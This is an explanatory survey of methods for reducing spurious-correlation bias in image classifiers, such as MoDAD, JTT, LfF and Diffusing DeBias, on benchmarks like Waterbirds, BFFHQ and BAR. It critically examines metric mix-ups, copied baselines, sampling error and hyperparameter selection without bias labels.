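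Having a separate detector for each class matters too. The biased network tends to place a young man among the old men, so his features are unusual for the "young" class but common in the dataset as a whole. Using a single detector for all classes reduced accuracy on BFFHQ's bias-conflicting images from 68.3% to 59.7%, slightly below ERM's 60.1%. The choice of anomaly-detection algorithm made less difference. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting images, three other anomaly detectors gave accuracies between 44.3% and 49.1%, all better than ERM.

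In step 5, starting from the ERM network worked much better than starting from the GCE network (50.5% against 38.4% on the same data), probably because the GCE network has learned less about the target.

MoDAD assumes that aligned images dominate every class and form a compact cluster in the network's features. Someone who doesn't know what the bias is may also not know whether there is one, so Pastore and colleagues tested MoDAD on the original CIFAR-10, which has no added bias. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.0% to 82.9%. In a similar test, Diffusing DeBias scored 84.2%, compared with 83.3% for ERM.

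### How well methods identify the conflicting images

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of identification, since calling every BFFHQ training image aligned would be 99.5% accurate. The usual alternative is the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged images that really conflict) with *recall* (the share of conflicting images that the method flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

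Pastore and colleagues compared MoDAD's F1, averaged over classes, with figures for three other methods.

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | MoDAD | BiaSwap | GEORGE | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 0.70 | – | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | – | – |

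If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.75 on BFFHQ would mean finding 72 of the 96 conflicting images and wrongly flagging 24 others. On Waterbirds, an F1 of 0.70 would mean finding 168 of about 240 and wrongly flagging 72 others.

GEORGE groups the images of each class into clusters with similar features and treats the clusters as groups. BiaSwap, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with BFFHQ, scores each image from 0 to 1. The score is one minus the biased model's confidence if its prediction is right, and the confidence itself if the prediction is wrong. BiaSwap flags every image that scores above the average. That threshold can be low. If 95% of images scored 0.05 and the rest scored 0.9, the average would be about 0.09, and BiaSwap would flag an image that the model classified correctly with 90% confidence.

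The comparison is weak in places because the figures for the other methods come from other papers, and the BFFHQ of Kim and colleagues had twice as many conflicting images as the version MoDAD used. JTT's 0.42 is also hard to reproduce from the group figures that Liu and colleagues published, which give about 0.31 if only waterbirds on land count as conflicting and about 0.47 if landbirds on water count too. Either way, MoDAD is well ahead on Waterbirds.

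In a more controlled test, Pastore and colleagues kept MoDAD's final training step but gave it JTT's list of suspected bias-conflicting images. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell from 68.3% to 61.1% on BFFHQ and from 89.4% to 87.9% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on BAR fell from 69.8% to 63.3%. Since only the list changed, better identification clearly improved accuracy, though not by much on Waterbirds.

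Diffusing DeBias complicates this conclusion. Ciranni and colleagues report that treating all of the biased model's errors as conflicting identifies conflicting images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. Flagging no images would be more accurate (95% and 99.5%), although they describe their own figures as very high. An accuracy of 96% means about 770 mistakes among BFFHQ's 19,200 training images, so F1 can't be higher than about 0.20. For Waterbirds the limit is about 0.48. Yet training Group DRO with this crude list gave a conflicting accuracy of 71.4% on BFFHQ, above MoDAD's 68.3%.

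One possible reason is that even a poor list concentrates the conflicting images. They could make up as much as 11% of the flagged images on BFFHQ, compared with 0.5% of the training set, and Group DRO may still work despite the wrongly flagged images. The stricter rule with three standard deviations raised the result to 74.7%, so a cleaner list probably still helps when the rest of the method stays the same. F1 is less useful for predicting which of two different methods will produce the better classifier.

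#### The oracle experiment

Pastore and colleagues ran MoDAD's final step on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the true bias labels to measure how much imperfect identification lowers accuracy. Researchers call such a run an *oracle* because it uses information that the method wouldn't normally have.

| Conflict ratio | ERM | MoDAD | MoDAD with true bias labels | Share of the possible gain that MoDAD achieved |
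|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21.43% | 27.26% | 35.98% | 40% |
| 2% | 30.37% | 41.27% | 45.47% | 72% |
| 5% | 39.88% | 50.48% | 53.84% | 76% |

At the most severe ratio, identification errors lowered MoDAD's score by almost nine points, and the method achieved less than half of the gain that perfect labels would have allowed. At the milder ratios, it achieved about three-quarters of that gain.

Even with perfect labels, accuracy was 36%, whereas Nam and colleagues' network reached about 80% after unbiased training on similar data. Much of that gap is probably due to the small number of conflicting images, which labelling doesn't increase. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a conflict ratio of 0.5% leaves at most 250 conflicting ones, or about 25 per class. The experiment covers only artificial data and one way of using the labels, so identification errors may affect accuracy differently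 on photographs.

### Making more conflicting examples

Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 that the variety of conflicting images matters more than how often they are repeated in training. They drew these images from either a varied pool (the version of a dataset with 5% conflicting images) or a narrow one (the 1% version), and made them either 50% or 1% of each training batch.

| Pool of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
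|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| Varied | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| Narrow | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| Narrow | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Training with two conflicting images from the varied pool in each batch of 256 worked better than training with 128 from the narrow pool. This is a problem for JTT and MoDAD because they mostly repeat or slightly alter the conflicting images they find.

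Their own method, which later papers call either DisEnt or DFA, creates new combinations of features. It has two encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. One should capture the target ($z_i$) and the other the bias ($z_b$). Two classifiers, $C_i$ and $C_b$, each receive the combined features $z = [z_i; z_b]$ and train on

$$L = W \cdot \mathrm{CE}(C_i(z), y) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{GCE}(C_b(z), y)$$

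where $W$ is LfF's weight and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method also stops each classifier's loss from adjusting the other's encoder, so that the two sets of features can specialise.

After some training, the method shuffles the bias features among the images in a batch. In BFFHQ, a young woman's age features might be combined with an old man's gender features. The combination resembles the features of a young man and keeps the label "young", but the method doesn't generate an image. The many aligned images thus supply variety that the few conflicting ones lack. Because the shuffle is random, about half of the new combinations in a two-class dataset would pair features from the same class, and these would usually still be aligned. With ten equal classes, about a tenth of the combinations would pair features from the same class.

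DisEnt assumes that a network can separate the target from the bias. It can't do this early in training, when the shuffled features are little more than noise, so Lee and colleagues delay the shuffling.

*BiasEdit*, by contrast, describes a method that changes the images themselves. A vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the method keeps the keywords that make the class more likely, then picks the one with the highest *mutual information*, which is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the class. In BFFHQ, it picked "woman" for young and "man" for old. The method needs both criteria. Mutual information alone produced "man" for both classes, while the first criterion alone produced "snacks" and "brazil", because a keyword that appears once or twice can easily occur in only one class.

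An image editor then follows written instructions to make two copies of each training image. One copy changes the bias attribute, such as by turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes the target, such as by turning the same woman into an old woman, and goes into the "old" class. The classifier trains on the originals and both sets of copies.

BiasEdit therefore works even when the training set has no conflicting images. In that setting, it raised conflicting accuracy from 38.0% with ordinary training to 62.5% on BFFHQ, and from 21.7% to 58.3% on Waterbirds. The gain doesn't come only from having more data, since a random sample of the same size as the original BFFHQ training set did almost as well. Editing also worked better than generating new pictures from captions, which lowered BFFHQ's average accuracy below that of ordinary training.

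As with BAR, a training set without conflicting images doesn't fully define the task, so BiasEdit relies on the class names. The method excludes keywords that match the class, and the editor can depict "old" and "woman" because of its own training. BiasEdit assumes that the classes have meaningful names, that the bias has a name too, and that an editor can change one without the other. These assumptions are reasonable for faces and backgrounds, but not for a bias such as a faint trace left by a particular camera. The main experiments didn't include BAR.

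### Searching for the bias in other ways

The assumption that the bias is easier to learn may not hold for every dataset or network. For this reason, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, look instead for differences in how well the classifier performs. Their method, DebiAN, alternates between training a classifier and training a second network, the discoverer. The discoverer divides the images of one class into two groups so that the classifier's average confidence in the correct answer differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then trains with extra weight on the group where it does worse. Because the search continues throughout training, it can find biases that appear late.

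The discoverer could cheat by putting every image in one group, so DebiAN adds a penalty for unequal groups:

$$L_{\text{UA}} = -\log\big(1 - |\text{share of group 1} - \text{share of group 2}|\big)$$

In effect, DebiAN replaces the assumption about what is easy to learn with a preference for groups of similar size, which is poorly suited to severe biases. It penalises uneven groups, so the correct division of BFFHQ's young people, 99.5% women and 0.5% men, receives a penalty of about 4.6, while an even split receives none. Li and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and report that the penalty helps on balance.

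*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a bias may be hard to detect in the features of the network that has learned it. Its method, CHORD, therefore also extracts features from the same images with other pretrained networks. In each set of features, CHORD calculates the centre of every class and marks an image as an outlier if it is closer to another class's centre than to its own. The outliers in each set give one possible way of splitting the classes.

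CHORD then tests each proposal in the original network's features. It learns to shrink the features that distinguish the outliers from the rest of their class, and checks which outliers move back to the right class. Suppose a network had two features, one for the bird and one for the background, with typical waterbirds at (2, 3) and typical landbirds at (−2, −3). A waterbird on land at (2, −3) would be closer to the landbirds. If CHORD shrank the background feature to a tenth, the image would be closer to the waterbirds. Outliers that move back in this way get extra weight when CHORD retrains the network's final layer. The other networks are no longer needed after retraining.

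The extra networks seem to contribute real information. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original features alone and 89.1% with all the features. When Li and colleagues replaced the other networks' splits with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.3%.

CHORD never retrains the rest of the network, so it assumes that the biased network has already learned usable features of the target but relies on them too little. Its worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds also depends on doing all of its debiasing on the validation images, whose group labels it doesn't use. The standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so about half of those images are bias-conflicting, compared with 5% of the training images that LfF, JTT and MoDAD learn from.

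## What the scores measure, and why published tables are hard to compare

CHORD's 93.1% on Waterbirds is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, while MoDAD's 89.4% is its accuracy on all bias-conflicting images together, so the higher figure doesn't show that CHORD is better. Papers also differ in the version of the dataset, the network, and whether the competing methods were rerun for the comparison.

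### Definitions

Suppose a test set has $N$ images in several groups. Group $g$ has $n_g$ images, and the model classifies a share $A_g$ of them correctly. *Average accuracy* is the share of all test images that the model gets right, so larger groups count for more:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\, A_g$$

*Conflicting accuracy* is the same calculation for the set $C$ of bias-conflicting groups:

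$$A_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_{g \in C} n_g A_g}{\sum_{g \in C} n_g}$$

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the group accuracies, whatever the size of the group:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g$$

*Class-averaged accuracy* is the plain mean of the accuracies $A_k$ on the $K$ classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one:

$$A_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images: 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each background. The table compares two models that have learned nothing about birds. One always predicts "landbird", and the other predicts from the background alone.

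| Score | Always "landbird" | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Conflicting accuracy | 77.8% | 0% |
| Class-averaged accuracy | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Average weighted by training groups | 76.8% | 95.0% |

The "landbird" model has high conflicting accuracy because 2,255 of the 2,897 conflicting images show landbirds on water. A method that favours the larger class can therefore appear to have removed the bias. Both models have low worst-group accuracy, but that score depends on far fewer images.

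The last row is a variant that papers often also call average accuracy. It weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set instead of the test set. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trace this practice to Sagawa and colleagues. The weighted average estimates a model's accuracy on new data with the same bias as the training data, so a model can score higher by using the background. Roder and Schweighofer used the plain average because some of their experiments remove whole groups from training.

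The choice matters less on BFFHQ, whose four test groups are equal in size. On BAR, most papers can report only average accuracy, which gives the diving class, with 159 images, almost four times the weight of the fishing class, with 42.

### The MoDAD and Diffusing DeBias results

Pastore and colleagues compared MoDAD with earlier methods on all three datasets. The table shows five of their rows, with the standard deviation over repeated runs where they report one.

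| Method | BAR, average | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, "conflicting" | BFFHQ, average | BFFHQ, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.00 ± 1.39 | 91.20 ± 0.76 | 84.31 ± 1.53 | 79.77 ± 0.23 | 60.13 ± 0.46 |
| LfF | 62.98 ± 2.76 | 97.50 | 75.20 | 75.23 ± 1.60 | 62.97 ± 3.22 |
| JTT | 68.53 ± 3.29 | 93.60 | 86.00 | 80.93 ± 0.69 | 62.20 ± 1.34 |
| DebiAN | 69.88 ± 2.92 | – | – | – | 62.80 ± 0.60 |
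| MoDAD | 69.83 ± 0.72 | 93.52 ± 0.73 | 89.43 ± 1.69 | 83.50 ± 1.39 | 68.33 ± 2.89 |

MoDAD's clearest lead is on BFFHQ, where its accuracy on bias-conflicting samples is 8.2 points above ERM's and 4.5 points above that of DisEnt, the next best method. On BAR, MoDAD ties with DebiAN, though MoDAD's results varied less between runs.

Conflicting accuracy also leaves out how well a method does on bias-aligned images, but this can be calculated from the BFFHQ columns. Half of the test images are bias-aligned, so the accuracy on those is twice the average minus the conflicting accuracy. That gives 99.4% for ERM, 98.7% for MoDAD and 87.5% for LfF. If both LfF figures come from the same runs, LfF gained about 3 points on conflicting images compared with ERM and lost about 12 on aligned ones, so its average fell. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off on Colored MNIST, where LfF did better than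 their own method, DebiAN, on conflicting images but much worse on aligned ones.

Diffusing DeBias later improved on MoDAD. Ciranni and colleagues report three runs for each of its two versions.

| Version | BAR, average | BFFHQ, average | BFFHQ, conflicting | Waterbirds, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags conflicting images for Group DRO | 70.40 ± 1.41 | 81.27 ± 0.88 | 74.67 ± 2.37 | 90.81 ± 0.68 |
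| Weights images as LfF does | 72.81 ± 1.02 | 83.15 ± 1.76 | 70.93 ± 0.14 | 91.56 ± 0.15 |

The best figures (72.81 on BAR, 74.67 on BFFHQ and 91.56 on Waterbirds) don't all come from the same version. Someone facing an unknown bias would have to pick one version without knowing which suits the data. Even on BFFHQ alone, the better version depends on the score, because the Group DRO version is 3.7 points higher on conflicting accuracy but 1.9 points lower on average accuracy.

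### A Waterbirds column that mixes two scores

Pastore and colleagues also list Group DRO for Waterbirds, with 93.5% average accuracy and 91.4% accuracy on bias-conflicting images. Ciranni and colleagues list the same 91.4% as worst-group accuracy. Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, list it as accuracy on "unbiased" test images, their term for bias-conflicting ones.

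Some of these labels can't be right. Exactly half of the images in the standard Waterbirds test set are conflicting, so the average can't exceed the midpoint between the conflicting accuracy and 100%. With a conflicting accuracy of 75.2%, LfF's average could be at most 87.6%, but the table lists 97.5%. JTT's could be at most 93.0%, but the table lists 93.6%. Even if LfF's 75.2% is actually worst-group accuracy, 97.5% is still too high, because the average would be only 97.3% if every error fell in one of the smallest groups. LfF's 97.5% is therefore almost certainly an average weighted by the sizes of the training groups. Under that weighting, a model that used only the background would score 95%.

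The rows for ERM and MoDAD pass this check, but the row for Morerio and colleagues' own method does not. Its score of 87.7% on "unbiased" test images means that its score on all test images could be at most 93.9%, but the reported score is 94.7%.

These mix-ups affect two of Pastore and colleagues' conclusions. They say LfF has the highest average accuracy on Waterbirds, but they compare a weighted average with plain ones. They also say MoDAD almost matches Group DRO, but they compare MoDAD's conflicting accuracy with Group DRO's worst-group accuracy. Conflicting accuracy is never lower than worst-group accuracy and can be much higher. If MoDAD classified 95% of landbirds on water correctly, its conflicting accuracy of 89.4% would mean it classified only about 70% of waterbirds on land correctly.

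Ciranni and colleagues list MoDAD's 89.4% as worst-group accuracy, but it was originally reported as conflicting accuracy. Both labels can be right only if MoDAD did equally well on both conflicting groups. The original label seems more likely to be right, because the ERM figure beside it, 84.3%, is well above the worst-group accuracies that other papers give for ERM (mostly between 60% and 75%). Part of that difference may arise because Pastore and colleagues sampled the two classes equally often even when training ERM. The safest conclusion is that MoDAD improved conflicting accuracy by about 5 points over the ERM model that Pastore and colleagues trained.

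### Ordinary training on BAR, from 35% to 96%

ERM's score on BAR varies more from paper to paper than it should. The highest figure in the table comes from *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026). That paper used CLIP, a large network trained to match web images with text, as a fixed *encoder* that turns each image into a list of numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The other rows use ResNet-18, a much smaller standard image network. A "pretrained" ResNet-18 has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

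| Source | ERM accuracy | Conflict ratio in training | Test set | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 35.3% | 5% | conflicting images only | ResNet-18 from scratch |
| Ciranni and colleagues | 51.9% | 0% | official | pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Morerio and colleagues | 53.5% | 0% | official | pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Pastore and colleagues | 58.0% | 0% | official | pretrained ResNet-18 |
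| Mertia and colleagues | 96.1% | 1% | another split | fixed CLIP encoder |

Pretraining probably explains most of the gap between the first row and the next three, since about 1,900 photographs are very few for a network that starts from random weights. Kuang and colleagues included some conflicting images in training, which should have made the task easier than the official version, but their ERM model still scored at least 16 points lower.

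The makeup of the test set matters as much. ERM's 81.4% in Lee and colleagues' 2022 comparison was measured on the rebuilt test set, half of which is typical pairs. If ERM got all of those right, its accuracy on the other half was about 63%, not far from Pastore and colleagues' 58.0%.

The three middle rows use the same images and the same kind of network, but their scores differ by 6 points. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers trained the network, and some from chance, since the 51.9% has a standard deviation of 5.9 points between runs. The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. Diffusing DeBias's 72.8% is 21 points above one ERM figure and 15 above another.

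CLIP raised the BAR score more than any debiasing method had. It reached 96.5% without training on BAR, by matching each photograph to written descriptions of the six actions. However, Mertia and colleagues did not get this score on the official test set of 654 images. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 569, but not out of 654.

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies. With ResNet-50, it is 62.6% in Ciranni and colleagues' table, 72.6% in Morerio and colleagues', and 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's. Kuang and colleagues found only 31% with ResNet-50 but 56.5% with the smaller ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so a larger network doesn't always do better.

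Artificial datasets have the same problem. At a conflict ratio of 5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF scores 59.9% in Morerio and colleagues' table and 50.7% in Pastore and colleagues'. The two papers describe different sets of image damage. Morerio and colleagues mention motion blur and Gaussian blur, which are not among the ten types Pastore and colleagues list.

### How much of a gain could be chance

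A test set is a sample, and a different sample of photographs would give a somewhat different score. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test images, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test images | Number | Accuracy | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, all | 654 | 70% | ±3.5 |
| BAR, fishing only | 42 | 70% | ±13.9 |
| BFFHQ, conflicting | 500 | 70% | ±4.0 |
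| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 642 | 90% | ±2.3 |
| Waterbirds, conflicting | 2,897 | 90% | ±1.1 |

The standard deviations in published tables show how much the score changes when researchers retrain the model and test it on the same images, so they don't include this error. For example, Diffusing DeBias's 70.93 ± 0.14 on BFFHQ is stable between runs, but it was still measured on about 500 conflicting photographs.

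Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest, because both methods tend to misclassify the same images. The precision depends on the number of images, $d$, that exactly one of the two methods gets right. A lead of $m$ images is larger than chance would usually produce if $m$ is greater than about $1.96\sqrt{d}$.

On BAR, Diffusing DeBias leads MoDAD by 3 points, or about 20 images. That lead is convincing only if $d$, the number of images that exactly one of the two methods classifies correctly, is below about 104. Each method misclassifies close to 30% of the images, so $d$ would be about 270 if their errors were unrelated. The true value is probably lower, but the published tables don't give it, so readers can't tell whether the lead is real.

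Several reported leads are much smaller:

- On BFFHQ, Diffusing DeBias is 1.1 points ahead of ETF-Debias, the method from *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*. This is about five images.
- On Waterbirds, Ciranni and colleagues point out that their 91.56% is higher than supervised Group DRO's 91.40%. If the worst group has 642 images, the difference is one bird.
- On BAR, Mertia and colleagues report that their linear classifier beats the best competitor's worst-group accuracy by 1.41 points. Nearly all the worst-group scores in that comparison are whole numbers of images out of 71, so this is one photograph.

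Gains over ERM are often too large to be plausibly explained by chance. MoDAD classifies about 77 more BAR images correctly than ERM does, which is more than chance would plausibly produce even if the two models disagreed on every test image. The evidence is nearly as strong for its lead of about 41 images on BFFHQ. These results are good evidence that MoDAD helps on these test sets, but they don't show which of the better methods is best.

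A method's settings can also change its score more than switching between two good methods does. Ciranni and colleagues tested five values of the setting that controls how closely their image generator follows the class label. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.56% at the value they chose, and between 87.07% and 89.87% at the other four.

### Copied baselines and failed replications

Many of the figures for competing methods come from earlier papers. On BAR, Pastore and colleagues and Ciranni and colleagues give identical means and standard deviations for LfF, JTT and DebiAN. The LfF figure, 62.98 ± 2.76, matches Nam and colleagues' 2020 result. Copying figures saves computing time and avoids a careless rerun of someone else's method, but it also puts results from different set-ups side by side and can spread mistakes. Ciranni and colleagues' table gives 62.03 ± 2.76 on BAR for both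 LWBC and DeNetDM. Two unrelated methods are very unlikely to share both a mean and a standard deviation, so at least one entry is probably wrong.

For BFFHQ, Li and colleagues trained DebiAN with the schedule from the original BiaSwap paper. They rejected the schedule Lee and colleagues used in 2021, which lowers the learning rate in steps, because it was more complicated. Pastore and colleagues list DebiAN's 62.80% and DisEnt's 63.87% in the same column, but the one-point difference could easily come from the schedules.

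The number of runs behind each score also differs. Morerio and colleagues averaged five runs of their own method on Corrupted CIFAR-10. They say the BiaSwap figures they copied came from a single run, which they presume was the best.

Rerunning a method doesn't always reproduce its published score. Li and colleagues used the official LfF code on Colored MNIST and couldn't match the published results. They say other users had reported the same problem on the code's public page. Users had also found it hard to reproduce the published CelebA results, which were measured on the validation set after the 50th and last pass through the training data. Li and colleagues instead chose the pass with the best validation accuracy, without using bias labels, and reported its accuracy on the test set. They were proposing a competing method, but the other users' reports make it less likely that they ran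 LfF badly.

On Waterbirds, reruns have also fallen short of the figures that most tables copy.

| Method | Commonly copied figure | Kuang and colleagues | Roder and Schweighofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 31% | 74.9% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 65.3% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

All figures are worst-group accuracies with ResNet-50. Kuang and colleagues say they used exactly the same setting as Liu and colleagues, who introduced JTT, but all three of their scores are lower, including ERM's, so something in the set-up probably differed. Roder and Schweighofer's result is harder to dismiss, because their ERM score is slightly higher than the usual one while their Group DRO score is 9 points lower. They used plain validation accuracy, without bias labels, to decide when to stop training, which may explain much of the gap.

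Diffusing DeBias scores 91.56% on Waterbirds, well above one Group DRO result (82.2%) and about level with another (91.4%), so the claim that it does better than a supervised method depends on which result is the right comparison. Comparisons are easier to interpret when one team runs every method on the same data and network, as Lee and colleagues did for nine methods in 2022.

### Large pretrained models on Waterbirds in 2026

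Larger models have not made Waterbirds easy. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them zero-shot (without training on the dataset). Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that reasons in writing before it answers. Qwen3-VL scored below a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, even though they told it to ignore the background. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

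A linear classifier on a fixed CLIP encoder did no better than ResNet-50 either. Mertia and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%, close to Roder and Schweighofer's 74.9% for ERM. Four existing methods for debiasing CLIP's output lowered the linear classifier's score to between 60.9% and 70.6%, while Mertia and colleagues' own method raised it to 80.0%. Their method finds pairs of very similar images from different classes and learns to move their representations apart, because such images usually share the bias attribute. It reached 82.0% when it classified images by comparing them with text descriptions instead of using the linear classifier.

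On BFFHQ, the encoder made a much bigger difference. At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, a linear classifier on CLIP's output reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% without debiasing. The best Diffusing DeBias result with ResNet-18 was 74.7%, even though it was measured by conflicting accuracy, which is more lenient. Changing the encoder therefore helped more than the best debiasing of a small network. The encoder may have mattered more on BFFHQ because web captions often mention whether a person is young or old, but seldom sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The word "waterbird" also suggests water.

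Even zero-shot scores depend on the set-up. Mertia and colleagues found that CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 39.6% and an average accuracy of 86.2% on Waterbirds, while Roder and Schweighofer found an average of only 60.0%. Differences in the CLIP version, the wording of the descriptions or the weighting of the average could all contribute to the gap.

Waterbirds still separates weak methods from strong ones, but it no longer ranks the strongest reliably, because their worst-group accuracies all lie between about 90% and 93% and sampling error alone is about 2 points either way. Roder and Schweighofer found much larger differences when they removed the 240 conflicting images from the training set.

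| Method | Worst-group accuracy, standard training set | Without conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Training with foreground masks | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

DFR retrains a network's last layer on data with equal numbers from every group, which is impossible if two groups are missing. AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer's method, cuts out each bird, fills the hole left in the background, and pastes birds onto other backgrounds during training. It needs rough outlines of the bird in only 287 images. AutoBackSwap and the method that uses foreground masks were both designed with the knowledge that the background was the problem, so neither result is evidence of how well a method copes with an unknown bias.

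## Choosing settings without bias labels

AutoBackSwap uses knowledge of the bias openly. A supposedly unsupervised experiment can also use it, less visibly, when researchers choose the settings. For JTT, they must choose when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat each listed image. For LfF, they must choose a value of $q$. Every method also needs a rule for deciding which checkpoint (saved version of the network) to test. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. If they need bias labels to calculate that score, the labels affect the result even though training never used them.

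### Why ordinary validation favours the biased model

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two versions of a bird classifier. Model A relies heavily on the background and model B relies mostly on the bird.

| Validation score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on aligned images | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on conflicting images | 40% | 85% |
| Average accuracy, 5% of images conflicting | 92.3% | 89.8% |
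| Average accuracy, half of images conflicting | 67.5% | 87.5% |

A validation set drawn at random from the training data has the same 5% share of conflicting images, so choosing by average accuracy favors model A. Model B would be chosen on a balanced set, but building one requires knowing which images conflict and uses up those rare images. A balanced set of 1,000 faces needs 500 conflicting ones, and the whole BFFHQ training set has 96.

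Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe a second problem, with early stopping. While they trained a network on Waterbirds, there was a period when its accuracy rose on conflicting images but fell on aligned ones, before the aligned accuracy recovered. Average accuracy dipped because most images are aligned. A researcher who stops training when validation accuracy falls would stop just as the network was starting to rely less on the background.

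They measure the damage with the *price of unawareness*, which compares the best worst-group accuracy among all the settings tried with the worst-group accuracy of the settings that validation accuracy selects:

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma} \text{WGA}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{val}})}$$

Here $\gamma$ is one combination of settings, and a value of 1 means that missing labels make no difference. On Waterbirds the value was 1.36 for JTT, 1.32 for LfF and 1.03 for ERM. With a ResNet-18, the JTT settings chosen by validation accuracy reached 44.5%, while the average over all the settings tried was 49.6%, so choosing at random would have worked better on average.

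### The Align-Conflict score

In their 2022 comparison, Lee and colleagues proposed a score that works on a skewed validation set. The Align-Conflict (AC) score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on aligned images, $a$, and the accuracy on conflicting images, $c$:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Model A, with accuracies of 95% and 40%, scores about 56%, well below the plain mean of 67.5%. Model B scores about 87%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so high accuracy on aligned images can't make up for low accuracy on conflicting ones. The score also doesn't depend on how many images of each kind there are.

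Lee and colleagues selected settings and checkpoints for nine methods, including ERM, first by average validation accuracy and then by AC score. The table gives the mean conflicting accuracy on the test set.

| Conflict ratio | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by AC | BFFHQ, chosen by average | BFFHQ, chosen by AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.3% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| 1% | 36.1% | 54.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
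| 2% | 34.4% | 54.9% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 61.1% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 69.9% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Changing only the selection rule added almost 19 points on Waterbirds at the most severe ratio, but 0.2 points on BFFHQ. This may be partly because the BFFHQ validation set at that ratio has only ten conflicting images, so conflicting accuracy moves in steps of ten points. But the Waterbirds validation sets were skewed too, so the small number of conflicting images can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the settings that do best on average on BFFHQ are also close to the best for conflicting images, so the two rules would mostly pick the same models.

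Computing the AC score requires knowing which validation images align with the bias and which conflict with it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that labelling a small validation set is far less work than labelling the training set. Every score in their comparison therefore depends on bias labels, including the scores of LfF and other methods that they mark as needing none in training.

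### How much JTT relies on labelled validation images

Liu and colleagues tested how much their method, JTT, depends on bias labels for tuning. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when they tuned it for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires the labels, and 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. On CelebA it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. LfF fell further than JTT on Waterbirds, from 78.0% to 44.1%. JTT tuned without labels scored about ten points below their ERM model (72.6%) on Waterbirds, although they had tuned ERM with the labels.

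Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation (a penalty that limits how closely a network fits its training data) and longer training, which both make it easier to memorise the exceptions. JTT also becomes ordinary training (ERM) when each listed image appears only once. A search over its settings can therefore select something close to ERM, because ERM scores well on a biased validation set.

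JTT needs few labels. With a tenth of the validation set (119 images), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9%, though it dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. However, those 119 images came from a balanced set, so about 14 of them would have been waterbirds on land. That group makes up only 1.2% of the training data, so someone labeling similarly skewed data would have to label about 1,200 images to find 14.

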